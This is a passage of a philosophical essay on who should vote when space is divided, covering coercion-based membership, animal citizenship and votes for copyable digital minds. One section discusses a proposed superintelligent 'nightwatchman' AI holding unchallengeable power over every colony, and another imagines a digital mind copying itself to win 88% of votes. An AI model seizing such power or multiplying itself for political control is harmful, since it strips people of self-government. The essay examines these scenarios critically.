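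James's objection applies more simply, since Ben is beyond the reach of Ana's guards until he sets out. The objection seems persuasive if only one star is guarded, but less so if all of space is divided, because anyone who left home would then arrive at somebody's border.

People who live in Ana's system, by contrast, fall under her power on either reading if she can tax, police and evict them. Those born there also meet James's stricter test, because they did not choose to live there and leaving might take longer than a lifetime. Such power therefore gives residents a claim to help make the local rules, while an exclusive title gives outsiders at most a claim to help make the general ones. A body could avoid part of the problem by assigning ownership without the power to govern.

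Outsiders may also be better off with protection than with a vote. Honohan (2023), in *Domination and migration*, agrees that border controls expose outsiders to arbitrary power, but recommends limiting states' discretion instead of requiring states to justify their controls democratically to everyone. In Ben's case, a rule that owners must let travellers pass and help a damaged ship would restrict Ana's power over him without giving him a say in her decisions.

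### An enforcer on every probe

Forethought describes a way to coerce the whole of a settled galaxy despite the distances involved. Every probe leaving the solar system would have to carry a superintelligent AI, called the "nightwatchman" after Robert Nozick's minimal state. This AI would keep enough power in each colony that nobody there could overcome it. To do so, it might need to monitor heavy industry and check any new superintelligence the colonists built. It would also stop probes from leaving unless they carried a copy of it, so later settlements would come under the same system.

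The proposal aims to forbid only seizing other people's resources, destroying the universe and causing astronomical amounts of suffering. Colonists would otherwise govern themselves. They could ask the AIs to enforce contracts with distant partners, and the AIs might also collect taxes for public goods. Forethought says it would probably oppose the plan without strong guarantees that the AIs would enforce nothing more.

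James's objection fails here because the AI enforcer travels with the colonists, who are never out of its reach. The AI can also physically stop them from acting. They are subject to coercion even if it never does, since Abizadeh counts people as subject to coercion when agents watch them and stand ready to use force. Their subjection could last for as long as anyone lives there, although Forethought suggests that the AIs might switch themselves off once the expansion of space has cut the galaxies off from one another.

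On Miller's account, the code would count as prevention because it rules out a handful of actions and leaves a vast range of others, so the colonists would have no claim to a vote on it. Taxes might be an exception, because they compel a specific action. It is hard to believe that an unchallengeable power over every inhabited system needs less democratic justification than a town's parking charges. Miller could answer that the colonists, unlike people applying from outside, are under a jurisdiction. But the claim he derives from jurisdiction in *Justice in Immigration* is to the protection of basic rights, which the nightwatchman might provide without consulting anyone.

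Forethought does allow for a vote. For instance, if everyone voted to add a prohibition, the AIs in every system would adopt it. But suppose Earth counts the votes of settlements up to 1,000 light years away. A proposal takes 1,000 years to reach the furthest settlements, and their votes take another 1,000 years to return. Each settlement, near or far, then hears the result 2,000 years after it voted, so nobody would live under the rule they had voted on unless people live for millennia.

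### Ten voters or twenty

The legal reading would give the group with 100 star systems a smaller electorate than the coercion reading would. A law can guide only those who can understand and follow it, which includes the adults, and the digital minds if they are capable of this. The coercion reading would also include the children and the dogs, because force can restrain them.

| Test of subjection | Members | Votes needed for a majority | Adults' share of the votes |
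|---|---|---|---|
| Bound by law, if digital minds cannot follow it | 10 adults | 6 | 100% |
| Bound by law, if digital minds can follow it | 10 adults, 5 digital minds | 8 | 67% |
| Open to coercion | 10 adults, 5 digital minds, 2 children, 3 dogs | 11 | 50% |

The last row is less certain than its arithmetic makes it look. Abizadeh objects to coercion because it invades autonomy, and a dog that forms no long-term projects isn't autonomous in Raz's sense. Including the dogs requires another reason, perhaps that any creature with interests of its own should have someone to speak for it if it is confined. The children have a better claim on Abizadeh's account, because coercion can hinder them from developing capacities they will later need. The case for including the digital minds depends largely on what counts as force. Abizadeh defines physical force as acting on a body or restricting the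 space in which it can move. A locked door fits that definition better than cutting the power supply does, but he allows that other ways of closing off someone's options in advance may also be coercive.

The 1,000 future people do not exist when the group votes, so nothing binds or coerces them then. They get no votes in the first division, and the adults hold between half and all of the votes instead of the 1% they would have if everyone born later counted too. But once those people are born, the division binds them every day. This is true even if they owe their lives to it, because the principle does not depend on whether a decision made anyone worse off. The principle therefore avoids the non-identity problem that the all-affected principle faces.

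If the principle applies for as long as a law is in force, and not only when it is adopted, each new generation can claim a say in whether to keep the division. The 1,000 newcomers would outnumber the original 20 members by fifty to one and could vote to redistribute every system. A permanent title would deny them that power, whereas a 100-year lease would return the question to whoever was alive when it expired. The same reasoning counts against a nightwatchman whose code nobody can change, though Forethought recognises that a code that was easy to update would also be easier for dangerous people to alter.

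### Borrowed laws and borrowed police

A membership principle is extensionally adequate if it includes the right people in each case. Andrić (2020) argues in *Is the All-Subjected Principle Extensionally Adequate?* that the all-subjected principle fails this test on both readings. His counterexamples involve legal norms of referral, by which one body of law makes another apply, and administrative assistance between countries.

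Suppose Ana's settlement passes a law adopting whatever building code Ben's settlement has in force. Every change Ben's council makes to the code then binds Ana's residents, so on the legal reading they should have votes in his council. But it would be odd if a settlement could join another's electorate by copying its laws. Now suppose Ana's police agree to collect fines for breaking Ben's traffic rules. Her settlement would then back those rules with force, so on the coercion reading all her residents might have a claim to vote on them.

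A defender of the principle could reply that Ana's own council binds and coerces her residents. They can vote to repeal the building law or end the agreement with Ben, so they need a say only in that council. This reply works for settlements free to stop cooperating, but it fails for the nightwatchman, which enforces a code that the colonists did not adopt and cannot repeal. They would need a say in the body that writes the code, however far away it is.

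### Whether a demos needs a state

In *The boundary problem in democratic theory*, Song (2012) rejects both the all-affected and the all-subjected principle as the main basis for membership. She objects that theorists who rely on these principles tend to treat democracy as only a procedure, when it is also a set of values such as equality. Joseph Schumpeter thought any people could define itself as it liked. Song follows Dahl in replying that the American South was undemocratic towards the black people it excluded. She thinks the values that explain this judgement also count against a demos without borders.

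For Song, political equality is part of what democracy is. It requires equal rights and liberties and an equal opportunity to use them, which people lose if others have much more money, knowledge or time for politics. Solidarity is a means to political equality because people who care about one another's interests are more willing to listen and to moderate their demands. Song argues that electorates based on affected interests or coercion would be too large to meet these conditions, and too unstable, since their membership might change from one decision to the next. In her view, a territorial state can secure equal rights, serve as the main site of solidarity and clearly link representatives to the people they represent. She also rejects a global demos under a world state.

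The best reply to Song comes from Abizadeh's discussion of self-determination. Equality among citizens does not settle what they owe to outsiders they coerce, and saying that a state's members should control its borders assumes an answer to who the members should be. Abizadeh accepts that people have less influence in a larger body, and therefore adopts a principle of subsidiarity, under which the smallest unit able to control a matter effectively should decide it. Each settlement could then make its own laws, while a wider body decided who received which star system. That wider body might still lack solidarity, so the reply does not fully answer Song, but her argument supports local government better than it supports exclusive control over the first division.

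Where no state exists, nobody performs the three functions that Song values. States on Earth could divide the stars on behalf of their own citizens, but she gives no reason to think this would be fair to anyone without a state to act for them. Alternatively, people could postpone most of the division until settlements had institutions that could protect equal rights. Her conditions would also limit the first division. If six adults took all 100 systems, the other four would depend on them for resources, and even an equal vote afterwards would not give the four an equal opportunity for influence. An electorate of 20 people who know each other well might have more solidarity than any modern state, but it would lose much of this once its members were light years apart.

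### Decisions without a general rule

Valentini uses everyday examples to argue against any general principle, and would instead choose the decision-makers in each case by the values at stake. A teacher can set an exam without giving her pupils a vote, because this serves their education. Someone can keep an intruder out of her apartment because her right to it does not depend on a vote. The all-subjected principle would wrongly give the pupils and the intruder a say.

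Valentini also doubts that a vote makes coercion compatible with autonomy, because an outvoted minority must still obey a law it thinks mistaken. Having a vote doesn't always create a duty to obey, either. In one of her examples, a neighbourhood votes for an expensive scheme to beautify its streets. A resident who had a vote but took no interest in the scheme does not seem obliged to pay for it. Valentini allows that participation can express people's equal status and give them a sense of ownership over a decision, but says these benefits compete with others, such as stability and the protection of basic rights.

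The best reply to Valentini is that her clearest examples depend on existing rights and institutions. The apartment has an owner and the school has a purpose, but nobody owns the 100 systems, and the group cannot appeal to the purpose of an established practice because it is about to create one. Asking which values the decision should serve will not help much if the adults favour secure property, the digital minds favour equal access to energy, and each side can use its preferred value to justify giving itself control. A general presumption that those who must live under the rules should help make them at least prevents whoever holds power from choosing a membership test that suits them. Other considerations can still outweigh this presumption, and Valentini could accept it on those terms.

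Her approach does not require a state, but it leaves more to argue about without one. It is most useful once people have settled somewhere and come to rely on particular terms. She thinks Britain's referendum on leaving the EU may have wronged EU citizens living in Britain, because they had moved there on terms that the result could take away and had no vote. Colonists who left Earth under a narrow nightwatchman code would have a similar complaint if people elsewhere later widened it without them. As with a contract, they should either take part in changing the code or keep their rights under the old one.

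## Animals as citizens: Donaldson and Kymlicka's proposal

Under the coercion test, the three dogs in the group with 100 star systems counted because a fence can restrain them. The writer Sue Donaldson and the political philosopher Will Kymlicka would count them because dogs already belong to the same society as people. Their book *Zoopolis* (2011) sorts animals by their relations with humans and gives each group a political status borrowed from human politics. Domesticated animals become citizens, and wild animals become sovereign communities. Untamed animals that live among people, such as city raccoons and crows, become denizens, who may stay where they are but do not belong to the shared society.

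### Why dogs and not whales

Donaldson and Kymlicka accept a strong form of animal rights, on which all sentient creatures, dogs and wolves alike, have a right not to serve merely as a means to human ends. *Animals and the Frontiers of Citizenship* (Kymlicka and Donaldson 2014) argues that people owe dogs more than this, because humans took their ancestors out of the wild, bred them to depend on human care and left them no independent life to return to. Kymlicka and Donaldson compare domesticated animals to a caste. When a society has brought people in as slaves, justice requires recognising their descendants as full members rather than sending them back to Africa, and citizenship is the legal tool for doing so.

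Domestication also makes shared citizenship feasible, because only animals that can trust, communicate and cooperate with another species at close quarters can be domesticated. Kymlicka and Donaldson ask anyone who doubts that this matters to imagine sharing a demos with spitting cobras, blue whales or Bengal tigers.

Their main example is a pair of oxen, Bill and Lou, who ploughed the fields of Green Mountain College in Vermont for ten years. Lou injured his leg, and Bill would not work with a new partner. The college decided to turn both into hamburgers for its cafeteria and refused a sanctuary's offer to take them for free. As citizens, the oxen would have had a right to retire. Kymlicka and Donaldson also list rights to residence, health care, safe work, protection from fire and flood, and having one's interests counted in the common good and in society's rules. Citizens also have duties.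 Dogs may have to learn not to bite, provided that the rules let both dogs and people flourish, and sheep might contribute by grazing around solar panels.

This ground for membership is closest to the affinity principle, although humans created the shared society by force. A decision may harm a whale more than it harms any dog without giving the whale a place in the demos. The argument for dogs would be stronger in space, because a dog in a settlement around another star could never leave, and the people who took it there would be responsible for that. The right of residence would also forbid the ten adults from abandoning the dogs on Earth to save fuel.

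### Dependent agency

A ward whom nobody consults could hold most of these rights. Donaldson and Kymlicka also want animals to participate. They model this on the disability movement, which for decades has campaigned against institutions that fed and protected people but decided everything for them. The movement added participation to the older aims of protection and provision. In the terms used here, provision is a kind of share and participation is a voice.

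Dogs cannot put their wishes into words, but neither can some citizens with severe cognitive disabilities. Donaldson and Kymlicka therefore rely on dependent agency, the ability to form and express preferences with the help of others who know the individual well. The helpers begin with what the person already knows, introduce a new activity or place in small steps, watch how she responds, and adjust the arrangement. They have to do this where she lives and works, because a national election or a parliamentary committee may mean nothing to her.

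In *Farmed Animal Sanctuaries* (2015), Donaldson and Kymlicka describe Botton Village in Yorkshire, where about 150 of the 280 residents have an intellectual disability. These residents live with host families, work on the farm or in the shops, and have recognised ways to get their wishes included in the village's plans. Randell and Cumella, who studied the village in 2009, attributed the good quality of life there partly to the fact that these residents were not openly subordinate to staff.

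The comparison supports the claim that someone can be a citizen without being independent. It is a weaker guide to interpreting what animals want, because many of Botton's residents can tell a helper that he has misunderstood them, while a dog can only go on behaving as it did, which people may not notice.

### How a sanctuary consults its animals

Sanctuaries for animals rescued from farming are the closest thing to a trial of animal citizenship. Donaldson and Kymlicka found that most sanctuaries let animals choose their food, friends and sleeping places (what they call "micro-agency"), but that staff decide larger questions, such as whether pigs live with cows, whether animals breed, and how far they may roam.

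Sanctuaries commonly keep species or breeds apart for safety. The Pig Preserve in Tennessee instead lets about 100 pigs of different breeds sort themselves into groups on 100 acres. It has taken in animals that other sanctuaries had labelled "problem pigs", and it reports that much of their aggression soon disappears. The other sanctuaries had blamed the fights on the pigs' temperament and responded by separating them. Donaldson and Kymlicka conclude that crowding and control had caused the fights. Nobody seems to have tested the Preserve's report independently.

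VINE, a sanctuary in Vermont, lets several species mix freely rather than setting a blanket rule about which belong together. The staff watch which animals seek one another out and which keep their distance, and they have built shelters that chickens can enter but cows cannot.

An episode at a private sanctuary near Kingston, Ontario, comes closer to a choice between ways of life. Three turkeys could fly over the fences, and the two females began spending time with wild turkeys outside. The sanctuary removed eggs to prevent breeding, and perhaps for that reason one female nested beyond the fence. She came back with a chick, and later left for good with the chick and the other female. Donaldson and Kymlicka suggest that the birds may have compared the two lives and picked the one they preferred. The birds could equally have followed the flock without comparing anything. But they had tried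 both lives and nobody forced them to leave, so their departure is better evidence of what they wanted than a keeper's guess would be.

In all these cases humans do the interpreting, and usually they are the same humans whose convenience is at stake. Donaldson and Kymlicka know that this is a problem. They draw on the sociologist Erving Goffman's work on asylums to argue that kind carers easily overlook the ways in which they control people, and they recommend several checks:

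- VINE's staff take important decisions in a barn among the animals, whose presence is meant to stop people from treating them as abstractions.
- An appointed advocate could challenge every restriction that staff defend as safe, practical or efficient.
- Outside vets, animal-behaviour experts and campaigners could give a second opinion.

Only the advocate resembles a representative, and none of these checks gives an animal a counted vote.

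Donaldson (2020), in *Animal Agora*, argues that considering animals' interests is no substitute for letting them take part in politics. She explores two ways to do this. People could pay more attention to animals within existing roles, so that when Bill the ox refused a new yoke-mate, they would treat this as a decision to stop work. They could also let animals into a shared public space, where citizens of several species would meet without a plan and reshape the place together. *Political Animals*, Donaldson and Kymlicka's summary of their 2025 book *Animals and the Right to Politics*, presents face-to-face politics with animals as one part of a system that still includes states and international bodies.

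### What a dog can show about another star

Suppose the group builds two trial habitats, one with Earth's gravity and one with a third of it, and lets the dogs move between them for six months. Their keepers record where the dogs sleep, eat and play, and whether they start to avoid either habitat. If the dogs keep leaving the low-gravity habitat, the group can alter or abandon it. The dogs have then influenced a decision about where they will live, although they don't know that anyone is making one.

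This works because the dogs experience both options and the group can still change course. Neither is true when deciding who owns a distant galaxy. Nothing a dog does favours one owner of the galaxy over another, so even someone who knows the dog well has no behaviour to interpret. Other decisions fall between these two cases.

| Decision | What the dogs can show | What a proxy must judge |
|---|---|---|
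| Which of two habitats they live in | Which one they prefer after trying both | Slow damage to bones or eyesight |
| Whether they join a voyage that cannot turn back | How they cope in a copy of the ship | Whether the life at the other end justifies the loss of any return |
| How much energy to reserve for animals | How much space and company they use now | How many animals there will be, and what they will need |
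| Who owns a distant galaxy | Nothing | Whether the owner's powers would endanger animals taken there |

For the entries in the last column, the proxy estimates what would be good for the dogs, as a trustee does for a baby. Donaldson and Kymlicka's best argument for participation is that animals, under the right conditions, may know better than we do how they want to live. This argument fails when the animals cannot try the alternatives. The proxy is also harder to hold to account. A dog that hates its habitat will eventually make this obvious, but a bad vote about a galaxy might harm only animals born long afterwards.

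How people divide space therefore affects how much say dogs can have. If one meeting fixes the rules for every future settlement, the dogs' preferences can inform almost none of those rules. If the meeting only assigns regions and leaves housing, breeding and work to each settlement, people there can watch how the animals live and adjust the rules. Smaller, later decisions would suit the dogs better, as they would suit people not yet born.

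### Wild animals as outside parties

Donaldson's example of a wild community in *Where politics fails* is J-pod, a group of orcas with its own history and culture off the coasts of British Columbia and Washington State. Human contact tends to harm the orcas, and they do not seek it. Donaldson argues that states should deal with J-pod as one nation deals with another. Human boat traffic, fishing and pollution in its waters would be "in effect subject to a veto".

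A seat in a human legislature would serve the orcas less well. Their representative would have one vote among hundreds and could be outvoted on whether to fill J-pod's waters with tankers. As members of the demos, the orcas would have to accept that result, whereas an outside party with its own territory could refuse. Donaldson and Kymlicka also hold that shared citizenship depends on trust and daily cooperation, which the orcas do not have with humans. For both reasons, the orcas' standing consists of a right to govern themselves and a claim to fair treatment by their neighbours.

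This standing would limit how space could be divided without giving orcas any stars. Their claim is to the waters where they live, and perhaps to more habitat on Earth as restitution, since Donaldson and Kymlicka think humans should expand and connect wild areas. But if the ten adults planned to surround the Sun with energy collectors, they might change the light and temperature of every ocean, and J-pod would have grounds to block the plan. An orca cannot object to a plan before it takes effect, so a human guardian would have to use the veto and would face the same difficulties as the dogs' proxy.

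Donaldson has since given up the word "sovereignty". She told Meijer in a 2025 interview, *Doing Politics with Animals*, that some readers had taken it as a defence of the modern nation state. She still defends self-government, which she thinks requires a lasting and fairly stable community rather than a set of affected interests added up afresh for each decision. This directly challenges the all-affected principle, and it seems right about orcas, whose young learn from their elders and would suffer if outsiders kept rearranging the group. Its implications are less clear for animals that settlers might release on an empty planet. Those animals would have no traditional territory, and the settlers would have chosen to create any hunger and predation that followed.

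Denizens occupy a middle position. Donaldson and Kymlicka suggest that a city could not build a highway that endangers its coyotes, but it could store food securely and frighten the coyotes away from houses. Mice that stowed away on a settlers' ship would probably have a similar status once established, with some claim to be left alone but none to medical care.

### Representatives for every sentient being

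Tying entitlements to membership disadvantages animals that aren't citizens. If a dog and a crow fall ill with the same disease, the dog is entitled to a vet because it is a citizen, but the crow, which may suffer just as much, is not, because it is only a denizen. Alasdair Cochrane, a political theorist who has criticised *Zoopolis* since soon after it appeared, thinks boundaries between groups should matter much less. His *Sentientist Politics* (2018) bases political standing on sentience and proposes dedicated representatives in democratic institutions to bring the interests of animals, including crows and orcas as well as dogs, into debates about the public good.

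Donaldson and Kymlicka (2013), in *A Defense of Animal Citizens and Sovereigns*, reply that a theory of animal rights has to take membership in bounded communities seriously. They add that duties of justice cross those boundaries, and that wild and denizen animals need political representation when human decisions affect them. The two sides are closer than they first appear, since both support representation for animals such as crows, but they disagree about its form. Donaldson objects to putting all animals under a single representative body, because the orcas of J-pod and a city's raccoons need different things from different authorities.

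They also disagree about freedom. Cochrane argues that animals do not frame and revise a conception of the good life, so humans may make the large decisions for them as long as their basic interests are satisfied. Donaldson and Kymlicka answer that many people and animals work out how to live by trial and error, without reflecting on it, and that doing so still matters to their well-being. The turkeys near Kingston are some evidence for this. But animals have nothing to try out when galaxies are being divided, and Cochrane's representatives would do much the same job as a citizen dog's proxy.

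Allocating votes is awkward for any scheme that includes every sentient being. If the settlers bring 10,000 fish, and each fish and each of the group's 20 other members has one vote, the fish's proxy would hold 99.8% of the votes. Cochrane avoids this by proposing a body of representatives instead of a vote for every animal, but somebody then has to decide how many representatives to have.

Robert Garner uses the all-affected principle to reach a similar conclusion. In a 2017 article on animals and democratic theory, he argues that democracies should take animals into account even when few humans care about them. If being affected entitles someone to a say, and political decisions affect animals' interests, then leaving those interests unrepresented is undemocratic. Human proxies would have to speak for the animals. Garner's case is simpler than Donaldson and Kymlicka's because he doesn't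 need to show that dogs belong to our society or can take part in politics. But it relies on a principle that leaves unclear who counts as affected. A dog that will never leave Earth has no obvious stake in a distant galaxy, so its proxy might have a strong claim to a say in what happens to the Sun but no claim over most of the cosmic endowment.

### Whether a dog can be a political agent

Christopher Hinchcliffe objected in 2015 that domesticated animals lack the political agency that citizenship requires. In *Political Animals?*, a 2014 review of *Zoopolis*, Grandjean similarly argued that animals are too innocent to be citizens because they lack responsibility, accountability and liberty. A dog can show that it dislikes a habitat by refusing to enter, but it is not proposing a policy on housing, and nobody can hold it responsible for the consequences.

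Donaldson replies, as she explains to Meijer, that many critics assume an agent must consciously intend to change political relationships or institutions. She prefers the political theorist Sharon Krause's account, on which agency is "the affirmation of one's subjective existence through concrete action in the world". Her main example is a troop of olive baboons whose most aggressive males died of tuberculosis. The survivors lived together more peacefully, young males who joined from elsewhere learned the new ways, and the change outlasted all the original baboons. Donaldson thinks the baboons experienced a different political order, preferred it and kept it going.

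She also criticizes the objection's assumption that only those who can justify rules to one another in abstract terms may govern. She says this requirement divides society into rulers and ruled, with many humans with cognitive disabilities among the ruled. Stacy Clifford Simplican calls this arrangement a "capacity contract".

The baboons are good evidence that animals can sustain their own social norms, but weaker evidence that a dog can take part in an institution alongside humans when it cannot perceive most of the institution's business. Krause's definition is also very broad, since a dog pulling on its lead affirms its existence through concrete action. If pulling on a lead can ever count as participation, it must be because the person holding the lead has some obligation to respond. The institution around the dog would then make the act political, so a group that wanted its dogs to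 have a voice would have to build such an institution.

Dan Hooley (2018) avoids the dispute by denying that citizenship depends on political agency, since infants and some people with very severe disabilities are citizens without it. This defence of the dogs' membership seems safer, although it means giving up much of the claim that they participate. It also puts the dogs in the same position as the group's two children, who may be citizens without casting votes of their own.

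### What the three dogs would get

| View | Voice | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Donaldson and Kymlicka: dogs are fellow citizens | Their behaviour guides decisions about daily life, and a proxy speaks for them on the rest | Housing, health care and retirement from common resources |
| Cochrane: dogs are sentient | Through dedicated representatives | Whatever their basic interests require |
| Garner: decisions affect dogs | Through a proxy, on those decisions | None guaranteed, though the proxy can ask for one |
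| Hinchcliffe's objection, if it succeeds | None as citizens | Protection only, on other moral grounds |

No dog could use an equal share of the star systems, and the real benefit would go to whoever managed the share. A guaranteed income for the dogs' care would serve them better, and it is compatible with every view that gives them a share.

Giving the dogs votes is more dangerous because the proxy who casts them may not be independent. The dogs' three votes deprive the ten adults of their majority only if the proxy is independent. If one of the adults is the proxy and always sides with the other nine, the adults control 13 of 20 votes, or 65%, compared with 59% when the dogs have none. Enfranchising the dogs would then strengthen the adults against the digital minds without helping the dogs.

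*Realizing Interspecies Democracy*, by Vink, Donaldson and Gagnon, presents different starting points for reform. Donaldson wants political institutions to formally involve animals, while Vink wants the law to give them inviolable political rights. In a group this small, the dogs probably need Vink's remedy first, with a right to food, care and room to run that the other 17 members cannot vote away.

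## Votes for digital minds that can be copied

Unlike the dogs, the group's five digital minds could probably read a motion, argue about it and cast their own ballots. But if they could vote, the number of voters would no longer be fixed. A digital mind with one vote this week could make 100 copies of itself, and if each copy could vote, they would have 101 votes between them next week.

### What a voter must be able to feel and judge

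Being affected by a decision cannot be enough for a vote. A law that bans chess programs frustrates the goal of every chess program, but only in the thin sense that a vaccine frustrates a virus. A defender of the all-affected principle has to say which interests count, or both would get a vote. Counting every being that has conscious experiences seems better than counting only those who can plan and run their own lives. The narrower rule would leave out the group's children and dogs, and would suggest that their interests do not matter politically at all. Under the broader rule, the digital minds would have a claim if they can feel anything, however well they reason.

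The all-subjected principle raises a different question, which is what a mind must be able to do before a law can bind it. There are at least three answers, each more demanding than the one before:

- It must be a legal person, which means that the law treats it as a holder of rights or duties. Legislatures have given this status to companies and rivers, so they could give it to a digital mind. But the ten adults could also keep the digital minds out of the electorate simply by refusing to grant it.
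- It must also be able to understand rules and follow them.
- It must also be able to recognise the law as legitimate, and not just avoid punishment as it would avoid a cliff edge. This takes moral judgement, and philosophers disagree about whether a machine could have that or only imitate it.

A vote of one's own seems to require the ability to feel and the ability to judge, and a mind might have only one of them. If it suffers but cannot follow an argument, it is in much the same position as the dogs and needs a protector or a proxy. A mind that experiences nothing may obey every law and give excellent advice, but it loses nothing when others outvote it. The rest of the example assumes that the five digital minds have both abilities. It is much less certain that any existing system does. *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (Bostrom and Shulman, 2023) says it is not obvious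 whether present AIs are conscious to any degree.

Jeff Sebo, who directs the Mind, Ethics, and Policy Program at New York University, tells Luisa Rodriguez in the interview *Jeff Sebo on digital minds* that a being deserves some moral consideration if there is a non-negligible chance that it matters. He compares this to drunk driving, which is wrong even if the chance of killing someone is only one in 1,000. He distinguishes rights that a person has everywhere, such as the right not to be killed unnecessarily, from political rights within a community. Political rights include the rights to live there, to have one's interests represented and to take part in decisions. Sebo leaves open how far AI systems might have them.

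His low bar is better suited to deciding which machines deserve consideration than which should get a vote. If a machine turns out to feel nothing, considering it wastes some care, but giving it a vote weakens everyone else's vote. If each of a million machines had a one in 1,000 chance of mattering, we would expect about 1,000 of them to matter, but all million would get a vote.

### Emma's missing vote

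Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, argue that denying a sufficiently human-like AI any say would wrong it. They imagine Emma, an emulated human brain that a company called OpenMind builds from scans of thousands of volunteers. OpenMind trains her for millions of subjective years, then sells her labour. Bradley and Saad list ten ways this treatment plausibly wrongs her, including deception, confinement and exploitation.

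The last of the ten is disenfranchisement. Emma's mind is so like an ordinary adult's that she probably has a similar interest in helping to shape the legal and economic rules she lives under, but she cannot vote, own property or sign a contract. OpenMind also stops her from forming political opinions, because it does not want its product to annoy customers.

The argument is persuasive for Emma because so little separates her from people who already vote. It is less persuasive for an AI of a very different design, which might have no interest in governing itself. It also doesn't prove that Emma should have an equal vote, since a smaller vote or a representative would also give her some say. Her copies seem to be owed whatever she is owed. OpenMind makes many copies of her before it releases her for mass use, so anyone who thinks Emma should vote needs a view about what happens when there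 are a million copies of her.

The public may not be eager to give her the vote. In a 2025 survey by Lucius Caviola and Bradford Saad, experts predicted that within ten years of the first digital minds, about half of citizens would support basic protection from harm for them and about a third would support civil rights beyond that. These are guesses about future opinion. Civil rights also include much besides voting, so support for the vote itself could be lower. Still, the prediction is close to the earlier example, in which four of the ten adults wanted to let the digital minds vote.

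### A hundred copies

Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom described the copying problem in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2020), three years before their *Propositions*. Anyone with enough hardware can copy software quickly and exactly, so digital populations could grow as much in a fraction of a human lifetime as human populations do over centuries. If every mind had a vote, the fastest-growing digital minds would soon form a huge majority and control welfare payments and the whole system of property.

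Suppose that in the group of ten adults and five digital minds, a digital mind named Iris makes 100 copies of herself, each with her memories and opinions. There are now 115 voters, and Iris and her copies have 101 of the votes, or 88%. The ten adults' share has fallen from 67% to 9%, and the other four digital minds' share from 27% to 3%. A majority is 58 votes, so Iris would win even if 43 of her copies joined everyone else in voting against her.

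Iris may not need the copies for long. Shulman and Bostrom expect that economic pressure could cause digital minds to be deleted and replaced often. If she runs 100 copies only on the day of the vote, they use as much computing time as one mind uses in 100 days. The extra votes could be very cheap, unless the law treated deleting a copy as killing someone.

*Liberalism Forever*, Goldstein and Salib's 2026 defence of markets and democracy for the far future, distinguishes two dangers. AIs might outnumber human voters, and any human or AI might produce voters who share its own preferences. Human parents can't easily do this, because children are expensive and often disagree with their parents about politics. But a rich adult could order 100 digital minds with his own opinions and gain the same 88% as Iris, so whoever could buy the most computing power would win the election.

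Copying also affects shares. An equal division of the 100 star systems among 15 members gives each 6.7. If copying raises the membership to 115, each gets about 0.87, and Iris's clan gets 88 in total. Shulman and Bostrom describe the same problem with a basic income. As the digital population grows, an equal payment would fall below what a human needs to survive. If officials instead spent the money wherever it bought the most life, they would fund a year for a digital mind rather than a day for a human.

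### One vote between all the copies

Shulman and Bostrom suggest that someone who makes duplicates of herself might have to share her voting power with them. Iris's clan would then have one vote between them, or 7% of the total, as she had before. If 61 of them favoured a motion and 40 opposed it, they could cast 0.6 of a vote for it and 0.4 against.

The rule works well soon after the copying but less well later. Suppose that after thirty years one copy has its own home and friends and disagrees with Iris about most things. The group's laws bind this copy as much as they bind Ben, but Ben's vote counts 101 times as much as the copy's.

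Iris would also lose almost all of her vote under this rule if a thief copied her against her will. The rule doesn't apply to the rich adult either, because his 100 digital minds are not duplicates of him. The group could make every creator share a vote with the minds he or she creates, but it would then have to explain why parents don't share theirs with their adult children.

How many votes the 101 should get depends largely on whether they are one individual or many. Shulman and Bostrom leave open whether an exact copy is a new person or another instance of the original. In their later paper, they say that running a program twice produces twice as much conscious experience as running it once. They also suggest that related copies might share rights and responsibilities. We already hold an adult responsible for what she did decades ago, and two recent copies may resemble each other more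 than she resembles her younger self.

Minds may therefore need to be counted differently for welfare than for votes. If the power supply to all 101 became painfully unreliable, 101 minds would suffer, and each one's suffering should count. But on the day they are made they all have the same opinions, so it seems reasonable to give them one vote. The group could begin with a shared vote, and each copy could get a full vote as its experiences and opinions diverge from the others'. Somebody would have to decide when that had happened, and copies that wanted separate votes would have a reason to exaggerate their differences.

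*How to Count AIs* (2026), which Yonathan Arbel wrote with Goldstein and Salib, covers the legal side of this question, including individuation and liability. Goldstein and Salib list individuation among the legal innovations that AIs with their own goals would require, since a court must know which AI owns something or has broken a contract. But a way of counting AIs that suits contracts may not suit elections. A court might treat Iris's clan as one company with one bank account, even if its members had come to disagree about politics.

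### Fast minds and slow ones

A simpler rule would give each copy a full vote at the age of 18, but a digital mind's subjective age depends on how fast it runs. Shulman and Bostrom think digital minds could run thousands of times faster than human ones, given enough hardware. They also argue that the benefit of a longer life should be measured in subjective time. At 1,000 times human speed, a copy would reach the subjective age of 18 in less than seven days.

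Shulman and Bostrom report the economist Robin Hanson's argument in *The Age of Em* (2016) that the cost of running an emulation rises roughly in proportion to its speed, up to speeds well above a human's. The hardware that runs 100 copies of Iris at human speed could therefore run one Iris about 100 times as fast. Either way, a calendar year would contain about 100 years of experience. But if every mind has one vote, the 100 copies have 100 votes and the fast Iris has one.

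Giving each digital mind one vote would also reward people for running minds slowly. If a mind running below human speed needed proportionally less hardware, the hardware that runs 100 copies at human speed could run 10,000 at a hundredth of that speed. Each slow copy would have a full vote but hardly any time to think before casting it.

Counting subjective years instead would remove that incentive, but votes would then depend on how much hardware someone could afford. Weighting votes by stakes, as Brighouse and Fleurbaey propose, would have a similar result, because a mind with more years of experience ahead of it generally has more to gain or lose. The group might do better to measure the waiting period in calendar years, which would stop anyone from producing new voters within a week, though not from producing them eighteen years in advance.

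### A ceiling on the digital vote

Goldstein and Salib mention limiting the AIs' combined votes to a fraction of the total. They compare such rules to the United States Senate, where each state has two seats whatever its population. If the group sets the limit at one third, the share the five digital minds had to begin with, Iris can never outvote the adults.

The limit does not protect the other four digital minds, though. They now share a third of the votes with Iris and her 100 copies, so their combined share falls from 27% to little more than 1%. The share they lose goes to Iris and her copies. Before the copying, Iris needed seven other voters to pass a motion, and now she and her copies need only three of the adults.

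The following table compares the shares. In its last row, the group allows each digital mind to make one copy, and all five do so.

| Rule | Iris and her copies | Other digital minds | Ten adults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any copying | 7% | 27% | 67% |
| One vote for every mind | 88% | 3% | 9% |
| Iris shares her vote with her copies | 7% | 27% | 67% |
| Digital minds limited to a third of the votes | 32% | 1% | 67% |
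| One copy allowed for each digital mind | 10% | 40% | 50% |

The group could combine the limit with a shared vote for copies, which would protect the other four. But the limit would still apply to digital minds who had made no copies. If 1,000 of them arrived from elsewhere, each with a different outlook, the ten adults would keep two thirds of the votes and the newcomers would have almost no influence. The adults might reasonably want temporary protection, but a permanent limit would let a shrinking minority govern everyone else.

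### No votes for servants

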